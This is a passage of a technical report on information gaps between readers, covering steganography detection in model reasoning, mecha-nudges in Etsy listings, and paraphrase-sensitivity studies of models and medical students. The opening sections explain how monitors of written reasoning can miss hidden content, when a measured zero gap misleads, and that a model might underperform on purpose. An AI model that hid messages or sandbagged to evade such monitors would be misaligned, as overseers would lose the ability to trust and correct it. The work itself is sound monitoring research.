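On a second text, the person gives the right answer 0.9 and the model gives it 0.7, so the gap is −0.36 bits and the average over both texts is only 0.03 bits. The two readers did almost equally well overall, but each got something from one text that the other reader missed. An experimenter interested in what people miss should look at the spread of the gaps as well as the average.

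### Comparing two readers

An overseer who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning will miss any content that helps the model but that the overseer can't read. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography. The standard ways to detect it compare a suspicious text with normal ones, but nobody has a collection of model reasoning known to be free of hidden content. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, need no such collection because they compare how much the same text helps two readers.

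Probabilities from different models are hard to compare, and overseers often care more about accuracy anyway. Anwar and colleagues therefore let the experimenter choose a utility function u(y, c), which scores a response c when the right answer is y. Let Z be the text under test and X whatever the reader already has, such as the maths problem that the text discusses. The best average score a class of readers can reach without the text is

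U_V(Y|X) = max over d in V of the average of u(y, d[x])

where d is a way of turning what the reader has into a response. U_V(Y|X,Z) is the best average score with the text. The gain is the generalised V-information:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X)

If the response is a probability distribution and u is the log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, this is V-information in bits, conditional on X. If u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the improvement in accuracy. The gap between readers A and B is then

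Δ = I_A(Z→Y|X) − I_B(Z→Y|X)

Anwar and colleagues call this the steganographic gap. It is the same as this report's information gap, except that it is measured in the units of u. They report all their results as accuracy, which can't be converted into bits because accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

To compare gaps across tasks, they divide by the first reader's gain:

Δ/I_A = 1 − I_B/I_A

When both the gap and A's gain are positive, the normalised gap is the share of A's gain that B doesn't get. In the worked example, 0.42 out of 0.68 bits gives 0.61. The normalised gap can be misleading when A gains little. In one test, two models had to predict a loan decision from a summary of the application, and the normalised gap was −1.00 even though both models were right 88% of the time with the summary. The comparison model had gained about 22 percentage points and the other one 11, because they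 started from different levels.

The method has three conditions of use:

- The experimenter can capture the text and show it to each reader separately.
- The experimenter can score the readers' responses in a controlled setting, before they have irreversible effects.
- The text affects the responses within the period of the test.

Written reasoning from a model usually meets all three conditions. The last condition fails if a model takes something from the text and acts on it only weeks later. With people, even the first condition is awkward to meet because a person can't unread a text, so their performance without it has to come from a test taken before they read it or from other people.

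### What changes the gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on school maths problems. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, wrote reasoning for each problem. It then had to answer the problem immediately, with and without that reasoning in front of it. The comparison reader did the same, but from a version in which the researchers had made some of the words unreadable. The comparison reader was either the same model or Qwen2.5-3B, a weaker one. The first reader was right about 32% of the time without the reasoning and 91% with it. The comparison readers' results were:

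| Comparison reader | Share of words unreadable | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | None | 32.3% | 91.7% | −1.0 |
| Same model | Half | 32.4% | 67.3% | 23.9 |
| Same model | All | 32.2% | 27.6% | 59.2 |
| Weaker model | None | 14.8% | 92.7% | −19.1 |
| Weaker model | A quarter | 14.9% | 75.6% | −2.5 |
| Weaker model | Half | 14.9% | 49.0% | 24.6 |

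When the same model read the same legible text on both sides of the comparison, the gap was close to zero, as it should be. The gap grew slowly at first as the text became less legible. With a fifth of the words unreadable, it was only 2.7 points, presumably because the remaining words were enough to reconstruct most of the reasoning.

The comparison reader did slightly worse with the fully unreadable version than with no reasoning at all. Anwar and colleagues counted the gain as zero rather than negative because a reader can ignore an unhelpful text, which is the principle of optional ignorance.

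The weaker model's results show how a gap in gains can mislead. With legible reasoning, it reached about the same accuracy as the stronger model, but it had started lower and so gained more, making the gap −19.1 points. That negative gap doesn't mean the stronger model missed anything. When a quarter of the words were unreadable, the weaker model was right 75.6% of the time and the stronger one about 90%, but the gap was still slightly negative. An overseer who looked only at the gap would have missed the weaker model's 15-point shortfall in accuracy. It is safer to report the gap alongside each reader's accuracy with and without the text.

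A positive gap can also arise when the text has no hidden content. Anwar and colleagues give the example of readers guessing a yes-or-no quantity from a noisy measurement. A reader who sets a sensible threshold is right 69% of the time, while a reader who always says "yes" is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap is due entirely to the second reader's lack of skill. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several comparison readers of different ability. If the gap persists with very capable readers, hidden content becomes a better explanation.

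A more capable model isn't always a better reader, though. In another test, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write reasoning in an unusual form, and the readers had to extract a secret from it. In one version, the ordinary GPT-4.1 extracted the secret 80% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 30%, which made their gaps 9 and 56 points respectively. Models from the same family may read each other's text more easily. Anwar and colleagues also mention GPT-5's stricter safeguards as a possible reason. If GPT-5 was refusing to extract secrets, those refusals account for part of its gap, and the test can't distinguish them from inability.

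The choice of question had an even larger effect. The researchers inserted a remark about being evaluated into some of the maths reasoning, then made the words hard to read while leaving enough information to solve the problems. The gap was 0.7 percentage points when the question asked for the answer to the maths problem, but 44.8 points when it asked whether the reasoning contained a remark about being evaluated. On that second question, the comparison reader did no better than chance. A monitor that had checked only whether it could follow the maths would have found nothing wrong.

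Reasoning time also affected the gap. In a task that involved tracking coin flips, the gap shrank as the researchers let the comparison reader reason about the text for longer. They confirmed that with more time, the reader more often worked out explicitly how to interpret the text. Under this measure, the same overseer therefore counts as a different reader when given an hour per page instead of a minute. More time can also lower the value of a text. If the readers in the maths test had been free to work on the problems themselves, the reasoning they were given would probably have helped all of them less.

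### Text that people and machines both read

The tests above compared models with each other on artificial texts. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for a difference between people and models in product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Shoppers increasingly reach Etsy through chatbots. The paper defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choices materially worse for people. This means that the bits of usable information increase for the machine and fall for people by no more than a small amount, which the researcher sets in advance. A seller can create a mecha-nudge unintentionally, for example by copying a successful competitor.

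Frey and Ethayarajh sampled from about 1.06 million listings from before the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and 5 million from afterward. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model standing in for a shopping assistant, read each listing's title and description and decided whether to select it or pass. They balanced the samples so that half the decisions were "select", which limits the usable information to at most 1 bit. They couldn't fine-tune ChatGPT, so they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to predict the decisions with and without the listing, separately for each period. They then used the pointwise method to calculate the bits of usable information.

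The older listings contained 0.645 bits of usable information about GPT-5-mini's decision, and the newer ones contained 0.788. The increase of 0.143 bits is 40% of the 0.355 bits that were still available. It means the decisions became easier to predict from the text, not that the model selected more products, since a description that makes a bad product easier to reject also adds usable information. Words such as "scarce" and "junk" made decisions more predictable, while some cheerful words, including "cheery", made them less predictable.

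The increase held up in most checks. Other models and prompts gave estimates mostly between 0.09 and 0.17 bits, and controlling for price, ratings and numbers of reviews left an increase of 0.117 bits. Prescription drug labels, whose wording regulators control tightly, changed by only 0.003 bits between the two periods. Frey and Ethayarajh also had GPT-5-mini rewrite old Etsy listings to test whether AI-written prose would produce the effect by itself. The rewriting produced an increase of only 0.019 bits. The gain was near zero for art and collectibles but about 0.25 bits for electronics.

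The timing also suggests that sellers were adapting to AI. The bits didn't rise before ChatGPT's release. They were 0.110 above the pre-release level in the first half of 2023, 0.054 above it a year later, and 0.120 above it in the first half of 2025, after ChatGPT could search live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh say that none of this proves sellers were adapting.

The company that supplied the data delivered the two periods as separate extracts, so a difference in how it selected listings would also appear as a jump at the release date. In the published summary, the most-reviewed older listing has 56 reviews and the most-reviewed newer one has 14,068. Older listings have had more time to collect reviews, so this gap is hard to explain if the company selected both sets in the same way. A difference in selection wouldn't so easily explain the dip and recovery after 2022.

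To measure what people got from the listings, Frey and Ethayarajh recruited 689 people online and kept the 525 whose stated probabilities were reasonably consistent. Each participant saw ten listings from each period and said whether the product appealed to them, using labels they chose themselves, such as "buy" and "skip". Each participant then estimated the probability that someone who saw the listing and a few anonymous facts about the participant would guess their choice. The information people got from the listings changed by an average of −0.015 bits between periods, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014. This is no clear change, whereas the machine's information had risen.

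That is weaker evidence than it looks, because people seem to have had very little information to lose. About 36% of their choices were positive in both periods. A guesser who knew only this would face 0.94 bits of uncertainty, and the stated probabilities for the older listings leave 0.89 bits. By this rough calculation, the older listings gave people about 0.05 bits of information about their choices. A fall of 0.044 bits, the lower end of the confidence interval, would have removed most of it. The low figure may reflect how people use a probability scale more than how well anyone could guess their choices. Frey and Ethayarajh did not directly measure people's uncertainty without the listings and assumed it hadn't changed between the periods.

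The human and machine figures also measure different things, since Llama predicted GPT-5-mini's decision while people assessed how predictable their own choice was. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give an information gap, because both readers would have to answer the same question. The study lacks an experiment that shows people some listings with GPT-5-mini's decisions and asks them to predict its decisions on new ones. If people did badly at this while Llama did well, the listings would contain information about GPT-5-mini's behaviour that Llama can use but people can't. The study supports a narrower claim, that listings became more informative about a model's decision without any visible change in how people responded to them.

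### What a measured zero covers

An overseer who finds no gap has learned only that one reader gained no more than another on the questions tested. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some possible text produces a zero gap on every listed question and a positive gap on a question outside the list. Adding questions still helps, because each new one can only reduce the range of hidden content that the whole list misses. They suggest basing the questions on specific harms the overseer wants to prevent. The test then also ignores hidden content irrelevant to those harms, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

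They prove a similar result about context. Suppose only the model can read a note that means "same as yesterday". If the test leaves out yesterday's order, the note doesn't help the model predict today's, so the measured gap is zero. Once the model is in use and knows yesterday's order, it can work out today's from the note. The missing context could also be a file, a web page, or the model's belief about whether it is being tested. A test should therefore give the readers as much as possible of the context the model will have in real use.

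A zero gap can also mean that both readers failed. In the loan test, the model that wrote the summaries had learned to let an applicant's nationality influence them. But when asked for the nationality, neither that model nor the comparison model gained anything from the summary, so the gap was zero. Better prompting or fine-tuning might have let one of them extract the nationality. The model under test might also do badly on purpose, which would make the gap look smaller. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do convincingly if the model doesn't know which comparison reader it has to match.

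Their comparison readers were all models. To check that people can follow a model's reasoning, they suggest using people, or models that approximate human understanding. That would measure the gap this report is about, but a capable model isn't a safe substitute for a person. If it reads a text as well as the first model does, the measured gap is zero, even though the people overseeing both models may be unable to read the text. An overseer who reports a gap of zero should say which questions the test included, who the readers were and how long they had.

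## Paraphrase tests: how far wording alone moves a model's output

Measuring an information gap takes two readers, but the model's wording term, I(T;B|M), needs only the model. An experimenter gives it several texts from the same meaning class and measures how much the output changes:

1. Write several variants of each text, by hand or with another model.
2. Ask people whether the variants say the same thing, and drop those they reject.
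3. Run the model on every variant with the same settings.
4. Compare the outputs within each meaning class.
5. Run one unchanged variant repeatedly, and subtract the change that repetition produces by itself.

A model can change its answer to an identical prompt even when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. Many experimenters assume that it won't, so they may skip repeating the original prompt as a check. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested this assumption on 500 pairings of a question with one of ten model versions. Changing the order of the options changed 113 answers, and repeating the identical prompt changed 26.

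At higher temperatures, random variation between runs can outweigh every other effect on the output. When Subasic and colleagues repeated grading prompts with the wording fixed, agreement was 0.89 at almost zero temperature and 0.39 at 0.7, a common setting.

### Counting the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the answer differs. With m wordings of a question, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) counts every pair:

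flip rate = (pairs of wordings with different answers) / [m(m − 1)/2]

Four wordings make six pairs, so a model that gives one odd answer out of four has a flip rate of 50%.

Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, making "no" three times as likely. An experimenter who compares only the most probable answer to each wording gets a flip rate of zero, because that answer is still "yes". Comparing randomly sampled answers isn't much better. Samples from the two wordings would differ 18.5% of the time, but two samples from the same wording would differ 17.5% of the time on average, so the rewording adds only one percentage point.

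Per-item KL divergence and JSD compare the two probability distributions directly. Here the KL divergence from the original to the rewording is 0.073 bits and the JSD is 0.021 bits. JSD is the more useful of the two for measuring the gap, because it equals the wording term. For k equally likely wordings with output distributions P₁ to P_k and average R, the wording term within one meaning class is

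I(T;B|M=m) = H(R) − (1/k) Σ H(P_i) = (1/k) Σ D(P_i‖R)

With two wordings, this is the ordinary JSD. Averaging over meaning classes, weighted by how common each class is, gives I(T;B|M). With more than two wordings, the experimenter has to compare each wording with the common average R. The mean JSD over all pairs, which *Confidence Without Cause* uses, is a different quantity. If a model always answers "yes" to two of four wordings and "no" to the other two, the wording term is 1 bit, but the mean over pairs is 0.67 bits.

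JSD requires the model's output probabilities, which some companies don't release. Free text also has no short list of possible answers to compare. One shortcut is to compare the probabilities of the first token of the response, but as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out, this shows only whether the model begins to answer the same way. The alternative is to sample many answers to each wording, which takes more computation and biases the estimate upward when the samples are small.

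Other measures tabulate the answers across a whole dataset. Let p_ab be the share of questions to which the model answers a in the original wording and b in the new one, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let p_a· and p_·b be the overall shares of each answer. The mutual information between paired answers and the phi coefficient are

MI = Σ p_ab log₂ [p_ab / (p_a· p_·b)]

φ = (p₁₁ p₀₀ − p₁₀ p₀₁) / √(p₁· p₀· p·₁ p·₀)

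This mutual information is easy to confuse with the wording term, but it usually runs the other way. A high value means that the answer to one wording predicts the answer to the other. Phi is 1 if the answers always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if rewording tends to reverse them. Both measures depend heavily on how common each answer is, as these invented results for 100 questions show:

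| "Yes" both times | "No" both times | Changed (half each way) | Flip rate | MI (bits) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 79 | 1 | 20 | 20% | under 0.001 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A model that reverses every answer gets the highest possible mutual information. A model that always says "yes" gets zero, even though rewording never changes its answer, and a model that answers at random also gets zero.

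None of these measures shows which way an edit pushes the model. A regression coefficient does, provided the edit has two opposite versions, such as changing a man to a woman and a woman to a man. Code them as d = +1 and d = −1, and let y be the log-odds of one answer, the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the alternative. Then

y(edited text) − y(comparison text) = β·d + error

and the usual estimate of β is the average of the differences after multiplying each by its d. Random changes cancel out, while a consistent push adds up.

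### Matching the baseline to the edit

If an auditor changes the patient in a medical question from a man to a woman and the model's diagnosis changes, the cause may be the new wording rather than the gender, because models react to changes in wording too. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a result is evidence about gender only if it exceeds the paraphrase baseline, the change that harmless rewording causes.

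One test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out any where gender was medically relevant. One version of each question swapped all the gendered words. Another version, the baseline, reworded a random sentence, changing about the same share of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27). Without the baseline, an auditor would have reported that changing a patient's gender changes about one diagnosis in seven.

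The result for a larger version, with 70 billion parameters, was less clear. The model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording (p = 0.04), and the average JSD was 0.041 against 0.032 (p = 0.02). This is modest evidence that gender had a small effect of its own on the larger model, which was about half as sensitive as the smaller one to either kind of edit.

Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions about 100 patient descriptions, with rewordings that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens. As more tokens changed, the share of answers that flipped grew from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a clinic visit. A baseline rewording that changes much more text than the edit being tested can therefore hide a real effect, and one that changes much less can create a false one.

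To match each paraphrase to the size of the edit, the researchers had GPT-5.2 reword each text up to 50 times, with feedback on how many tokens it had changed, until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target. In one description of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" before "intense ache". Matching succeeded for 153 of 157 edits that changed at most 5% of the tokens, but for only 43 of 196 that changed more than 20%. Counting tokens also ignores where the changes fall. In the MedQA test, the gender swap could affect several sentences while the rewording stayed within one.

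A method this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tested it on a case with an obvious answer. They swapped the gendered words and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, respectively, far above the baseline. For the larger model, phi was 1.92 lower than under rewording, where the largest possible difference is 2. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on answers to the same question.

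The baseline also weakens some earlier findings of bias. When a pain treatment study was repeated with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were statistically significant. For 4 of the 5, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This overlap alone doesn't show that rewording accounts for the differences, since two significant effects can differ in size and direction, and in three of the five findings the model refused treatment to Asian men more often. But Yang and colleagues tested the direction with a regression against the matched paraphrases and found no clear difference between Asian and white men (p = 0.43). With only 50 patient descriptions, the test could have missed a small difference.

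### A real effect that flips almost no answers

Yang and colleagues also gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. They compared the effect of swapping the person's gender with the effect of a matched paraphrase. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and the average JSD was 0.005 higher. Anyone looking at those figures would probably call the model unbiased.

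In the regression, changing a biography to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, enough to turn an even chance into 38%. Few answers flipped, because the log-odds typically varied by 15 or more and few biographies were near even. A shift of this size would matter in a task with many borderline cases, such as choosing between similar job applicants. The effect was about the same size when the comparison text was the original biography preceded by the irrelevant sentence "This profile has been viewed".

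On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant effect for the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.09), but JSD still showed one (p = 0.00002). In simulations with effects of known size, JSD and KL divergence sometimes detected moderate shifts almost every time under conditions where the flip rate, mutual information and phi detected them little more often than their 5% false-alarm rate. When the model answered "yes" to 99 of 100 questions, mutual information and phi never detected a shift of any size. The simulations gave JSD and KL exact probabilities, so an experimenter who can only sample answers will lose some of that advantage.

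### Asking people whether two texts are equivalent

The test isolates the effect of wording only if the variants mean the same thing. To check this, Subasic and colleagues had three people rate each pair of grading prompts. The average rating was 76 out of 100, and the raters were fairly consistent with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (interpreted the same way as Fleiss' kappa).

People might call two instructions equivalent and still follow them differently. The researchers therefore hired ten annotators to grade 650 items using the reworded instructions, never giving them the same item twice in a row under different instructions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.80. If the rescaling mapped −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, the ordinary kappa is 0.60, which is still above the models' average of 0.40. (The paper's text also gives 0.24 for the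 models, but the results listed by task average 0.40.) The human figure probably also includes ordinary disagreement between annotators, which would make people look more sensitive to wording than they are.

The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and a Qwen3 model. Their agreement depended on the task, averaging 0.69 when they judged whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, 0.47 when they compared an answer with a correct one, and 0.26 when they judged the general quality of a reply. Wording seems to affect judgments more when the criteria are vague.

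People can check some kinds of paraphrase more reliably than others. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 write five kinds of paraphrase. Annotators judged whether each of the 4,452 paraphrases followed its instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76 and 0.92 for changed prepositions, depending on which model wrote them, but only 0.23 and 0.16 for synonyms. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the low synonym scores aren't evidence that people disagreed much about meaning.

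Human checks are expensive, so many researchers use models for most of the checking. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used two models to judge 285 rewritten prompts and dropped any that either model rejected. The researchers then inspected 50 of the rewritten prompts themselves and found no changes in meaning. This is a sensible compromise for a large test, but model judges and the model under test may both treat two texts as identical when people would see a difference, and the pair would then pass the screening.

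### If no paraphrase is perfect

Almost any rewording shifts the emphasis a little. In a medical description, "a somewhat intense ache" and "a fairly intense ache" might suggest slightly different levels of pain. A critic can therefore argue that a paraphrase test always measures the effect of small changes in meaning as well as changes in wording.

Yang and colleagues reply that this makes their comparison conservative. If the paraphrases change the meaning a little, the baseline rises, and the effect of gender must be larger to exceed it. An effect that still exceeds it, as in the biographies, is therefore more convincing. If an effect doesn't exceed the baseline, it may still exist, but the test couldn't distinguish it from rewording.

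That reply works when the paraphrase is the control, but not when the effect of paraphrasing is itself the finding, as it is for Subasic and colleagues and for anyone estimating the wording term. In those cases, leftover differences in meaning inflate the result. Showing that wording matters requires strict checks that the variants are equivalent and, ideally, people's responses to the same variants, so that any change that also appears in people's responses can be attributed to meaning.

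Subasic and colleagues take the objection seriously and suggest that models pick up hints that people also use in conversation, such as how formal a request is or which points it spells out. They sorted their prompts by six such features, including the role given to the grader, the length of the introduction and the layout of the criteria, and found that none was consistently associated with higher agreement between models. The prompts could still differ in meaning, but only in subtler ways than the researchers looked for.

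### Which rewordings and which questions

An average over mixed paraphrases can hide opposite effects. Chataigner and colleagues tested nine open models with at most 12 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, MPT, Falcon and Gemma 3 families. On a test of social bias, controlled paraphrases lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by only 0.12% overall, relative to its original score. But more formal wording raised it by 1.92%, and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

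Some of the larger swings deserve less trust. Gemma3-12B's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when the researchers switched between active and passive sentences. Their automatic filter handled this kind of paraphrase worst, and only 43% of the active-passive paraphrases it accepted were valid by human judgment. Some of the drop could come from bad paraphrases, and some could be chance, because the researchers examined many small groups of questions.

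Rewording may also expose memorisation, because a model that saw a test question during training might recall the answer from the exact words. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded about 600 school science questions from a public test called ARC. The accuracy of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Memorisation would produce this drop, but so would paraphrases that are harder to understand or slightly wrong, and Navarro Carranza found some that had added or lost information. To separate these explanations, one could reword questions written after the models' training ended. If accuracy fell just as much on those, memorisation couldn't be the main cause.

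The wording of the answer options also affects scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option using the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability. This reduced score gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points on ARC in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It also narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores in four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. So part of the apparent difference in knowledge between languages came from how the answers were phrased.

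### Results from current models

Newer models remain sensitive to wording in some tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) gave four recent models six wordings of a request to describe a creature from another planet, and scored how structurally novel the creatures were. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. One wording adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which arguably changes the meaning. Without that wording, GPT-6 Astra's average scores still vary by a factor of two. Each average comes from only ten responses, so some of the variation is noise.

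Rewording a question can also change which sources an answer relies on. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) paraphrased 30 search questions and compared the websites that models cited for each version. The set of sites changed for every question with Gemini-3-flash, for 83% of questions with GPT-5.4 and for 13% with GPT-4o. Some of these changes might have occurred even if the same question had been asked twice. A set counted as changed if even one site was added or missing, but the two sets from Gemini-3-flash usually had little in common.

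Small changes in a model's answers can add up when they go in the same direction. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the Political Compass questionnaire in its original English and in a version translated into German and back, which altered 53 of the 62 statements. For four of the five models, the overall economic score moved 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10, even though the models' answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.92. A shift that affects all the answers equally doesn't change the correlation. The researchers ran the two versions in separate sessions, and translating back and forth may have changed some meanings, so the wording may not explain the whole shift.

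In other tasks, wording has little effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. Paraphrasing changed its choices significantly in 3 of 30 tests, when one or two would be expected by chance. Presenting the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post or some other text changed them significantly in 22 of 60. People might also answer differently for a news article than for a Reddit post, so this change in context belongs at least partly to the meaning term.

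### Writing instructions, rules and grading prompts

Suppose an overseer changes "avoid giving medical advice" to "never give medical advice" in a model's instructions, and the violation rate falls from 8% to 5%. The drop may come from the stricter meaning or just from the change in wording. To find out, the overseer can make several one-word edits that keep the original rule's meaning and measure how much the violation rate varies. The overseer should also check that removing the rule has a large effect, since the rate would also vary little if the model ignored the rule.

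Searching for the best wording is unlikely to help much. Subasic and colleagues compared five wordings of a grading prompt, including the original, on three sets of items with human grades. The original ranked third or fourth by how well its grades correlated with people's, but the best wording improved the correlation by at most 0.02 and was not the same on every set. Different wordings gave different verdicts on individual items but were about equally good overall.

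Combining wordings brings the model's grades closer to human grades. When the researchers kept only grades that more than half of the five wordings agreed on, the correlation with human grades rose from 0.42 to 0.63 on one set, from 0.47 to 0.62 on another and from 0.49 to 0.55 on the third. Part of the gain comes from leaving out hard cases, since about 41% of items graded on a numerical scale had no majority. Filling those in with the average grade gave correlations of 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52. The researchers didn't test whether asking the same question five times would help as much. But *Mapping from Meaning* supports varying the wording, since it found that sampling answers across paraphrases made models' confidence match their accuracy better without making them less accurate.

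The wording of a grading prompt can also change which model ranks first. When a model graded four others on the correctness of their answers, their places in the ranking changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. In one test of conversation quality the ranking never changed, even though individual grades for that kind of task were less consistent. Presumably the order is more stable when the models differ more in quality. An overseer choosing between two systems should therefore rank them under several wordings and treat them as tied if the order changes.

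Grading an item with five wordings of the prompt costs five times as much as grading it with one. Subasic and colleagues reduced this to about twice the cost of a single grade by training a small classifier to predict which items needed more than one wording. This method recovered 86% of the decisions that all five wordings would have produced. Items on which the wordings still disagree are good ones to pass to a person, because otherwise their grade depends on how someone happened to phrase the prompt.

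## People and models given the same reworded texts

A paraphrase test on a model measures only how the model reads the reworded texts, so an experimenter who wants to measure the information gap also has to give those texts to people. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) warns against comparing models to untested assumptions about how people behave.

### Medical students and models read the same patients

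Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 patient descriptions to 36 medical students and four models. For each description, readers answered three yes-or-no questions: should the patient manage the problem at home, should the patient visit a clinic or emergency department, and does the patient need a resource such as a lab test or a referral? Three students read each description, which produced 7,200 human answers. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question three times, which produced 28,800 model answers.

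Of the 800 descriptions, 500 came from 100 originals. Half of the originals were cancer patients' records and messages, and half were health questions from Reddit. Llama-3-8B edited each original in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of"), and making the patient more expressive ("wow", "really"). The other 300 descriptions came from 100 exam and dermatology cases. GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then summarised the patient's replies.

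For the gender and style edits, Gourabathina and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a reader's answers to the original and edited versions. It was significantly higher for the students than for the models in nearly every comparison, so they concluded that these edits influence models more than people.

Changing the format, by contrast, affected students more than the models. When students read summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended home care over 30 percentage points more often and tests or referrals about 20 points less often. The models' overall rates barely changed. On individual cases, students also changed their recommendations about 20 points more often than the models did.

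### A perfectly stable reader can score near zero

The mutual information between two sets of answers can't exceed the entropy of either set. If A stands for the answers to the originals and A′ for the answers to the edited versions, then

I(A;A′) ≤ min[H(A), H(A′)]

This matters because the models almost always recommended a test or referral and almost never recommended home care. When Yang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to the resource question for 99% of the original descriptions, to the clinic question for 89% and to the home-care question for 10%. Even if it never changed an answer, its mutual information would be at most 0.08, 0.50 and 0.47 bits, respectively.

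The students recommended home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models, so their answers to that question were more evenly split and could have higher mutual information. A reader who says "yes" to half the cases and changes one answer in three, equally often in each direction, scores 0.08 bits, the same as a reader who says "yes" 99% of the time and never changes an answer. The students' higher mutual information is therefore weak evidence that their answers were more stable than the models'.

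Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't help much. If a model answers "no" in only one case out of 100, the result depends entirely on that case.

Other figures from the same experiment suggest that the expressive style greatly affected the students. The majority of students agreed with the majority of models about home care for 38% of the original cancer messages and 94% of the expressive versions. Three of the four models almost never recommended home care for these patients, so changes in the models' recommendations can't explain most of the increase. The student majority apparently went from recommending home care in roughly 60% of cases to roughly 6%.

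They may have had good reason, because some of the edits changed the meaning along with the style. In one original message, a patient who almost fainted asks what would help. In the expressive version, the patient is also "seriously worried" and asks about going to the emergency room. The unsure version suggests low blood pressure as a cause and drinking water as a remedy. Neither people's nor models' responses to such edits can be attributed entirely to the wording term.

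### The models against a paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests with Llama's 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, and compared each edit with a size-matched paraphrase. Four edits, three questions and two models made 24 comparisons, each with five measures, for a total of 120 tests.

After correction for the number of tests, only 5 of the 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved the expressive style and the smaller model, and they came from two of the 24 comparisons. On home care, the expressive style changed that model's answers 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The gender edits never had a larger effect than paraphrasing.

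When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with repeated runs of the original prompt, a weaker control, 14 of the 24 comparisons showed an effect. Twelve of those effects disappeared when they used the paraphrases as the control instead.

Size matching often failed for long edits, so many of the style edits changed more text than their paraphrases and were more likely to show an effect. This makes the null results for style more convincing and the finding about the expressive style less convincing. The tests could still have missed moderate effects because they used only 100 cases and a strict threshold.

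This is good evidence against the claim that these models are especially sensitive to a patient's gender. It doesn't show whether models are more sensitive than people, because Yang and colleagues had no human readers. They also didn't rerun GPT-4 or Palmyra-Med. A model that reacts equally to gender swaps and harmless paraphrases may still react to both more than people do. In that case, the original conclusion would be right about the size of the gap between models and people but wrong to attribute it to gender.

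### Different students read each version

No student saw two versions of the same case, since that could have revealed the edit. Comparing two versions therefore also meant comparing different students, and students often disagreed about the same text. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. If half of all answers are "yes" and kappa is 0.3, two students who read an identical description will disagree

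(1 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 35%

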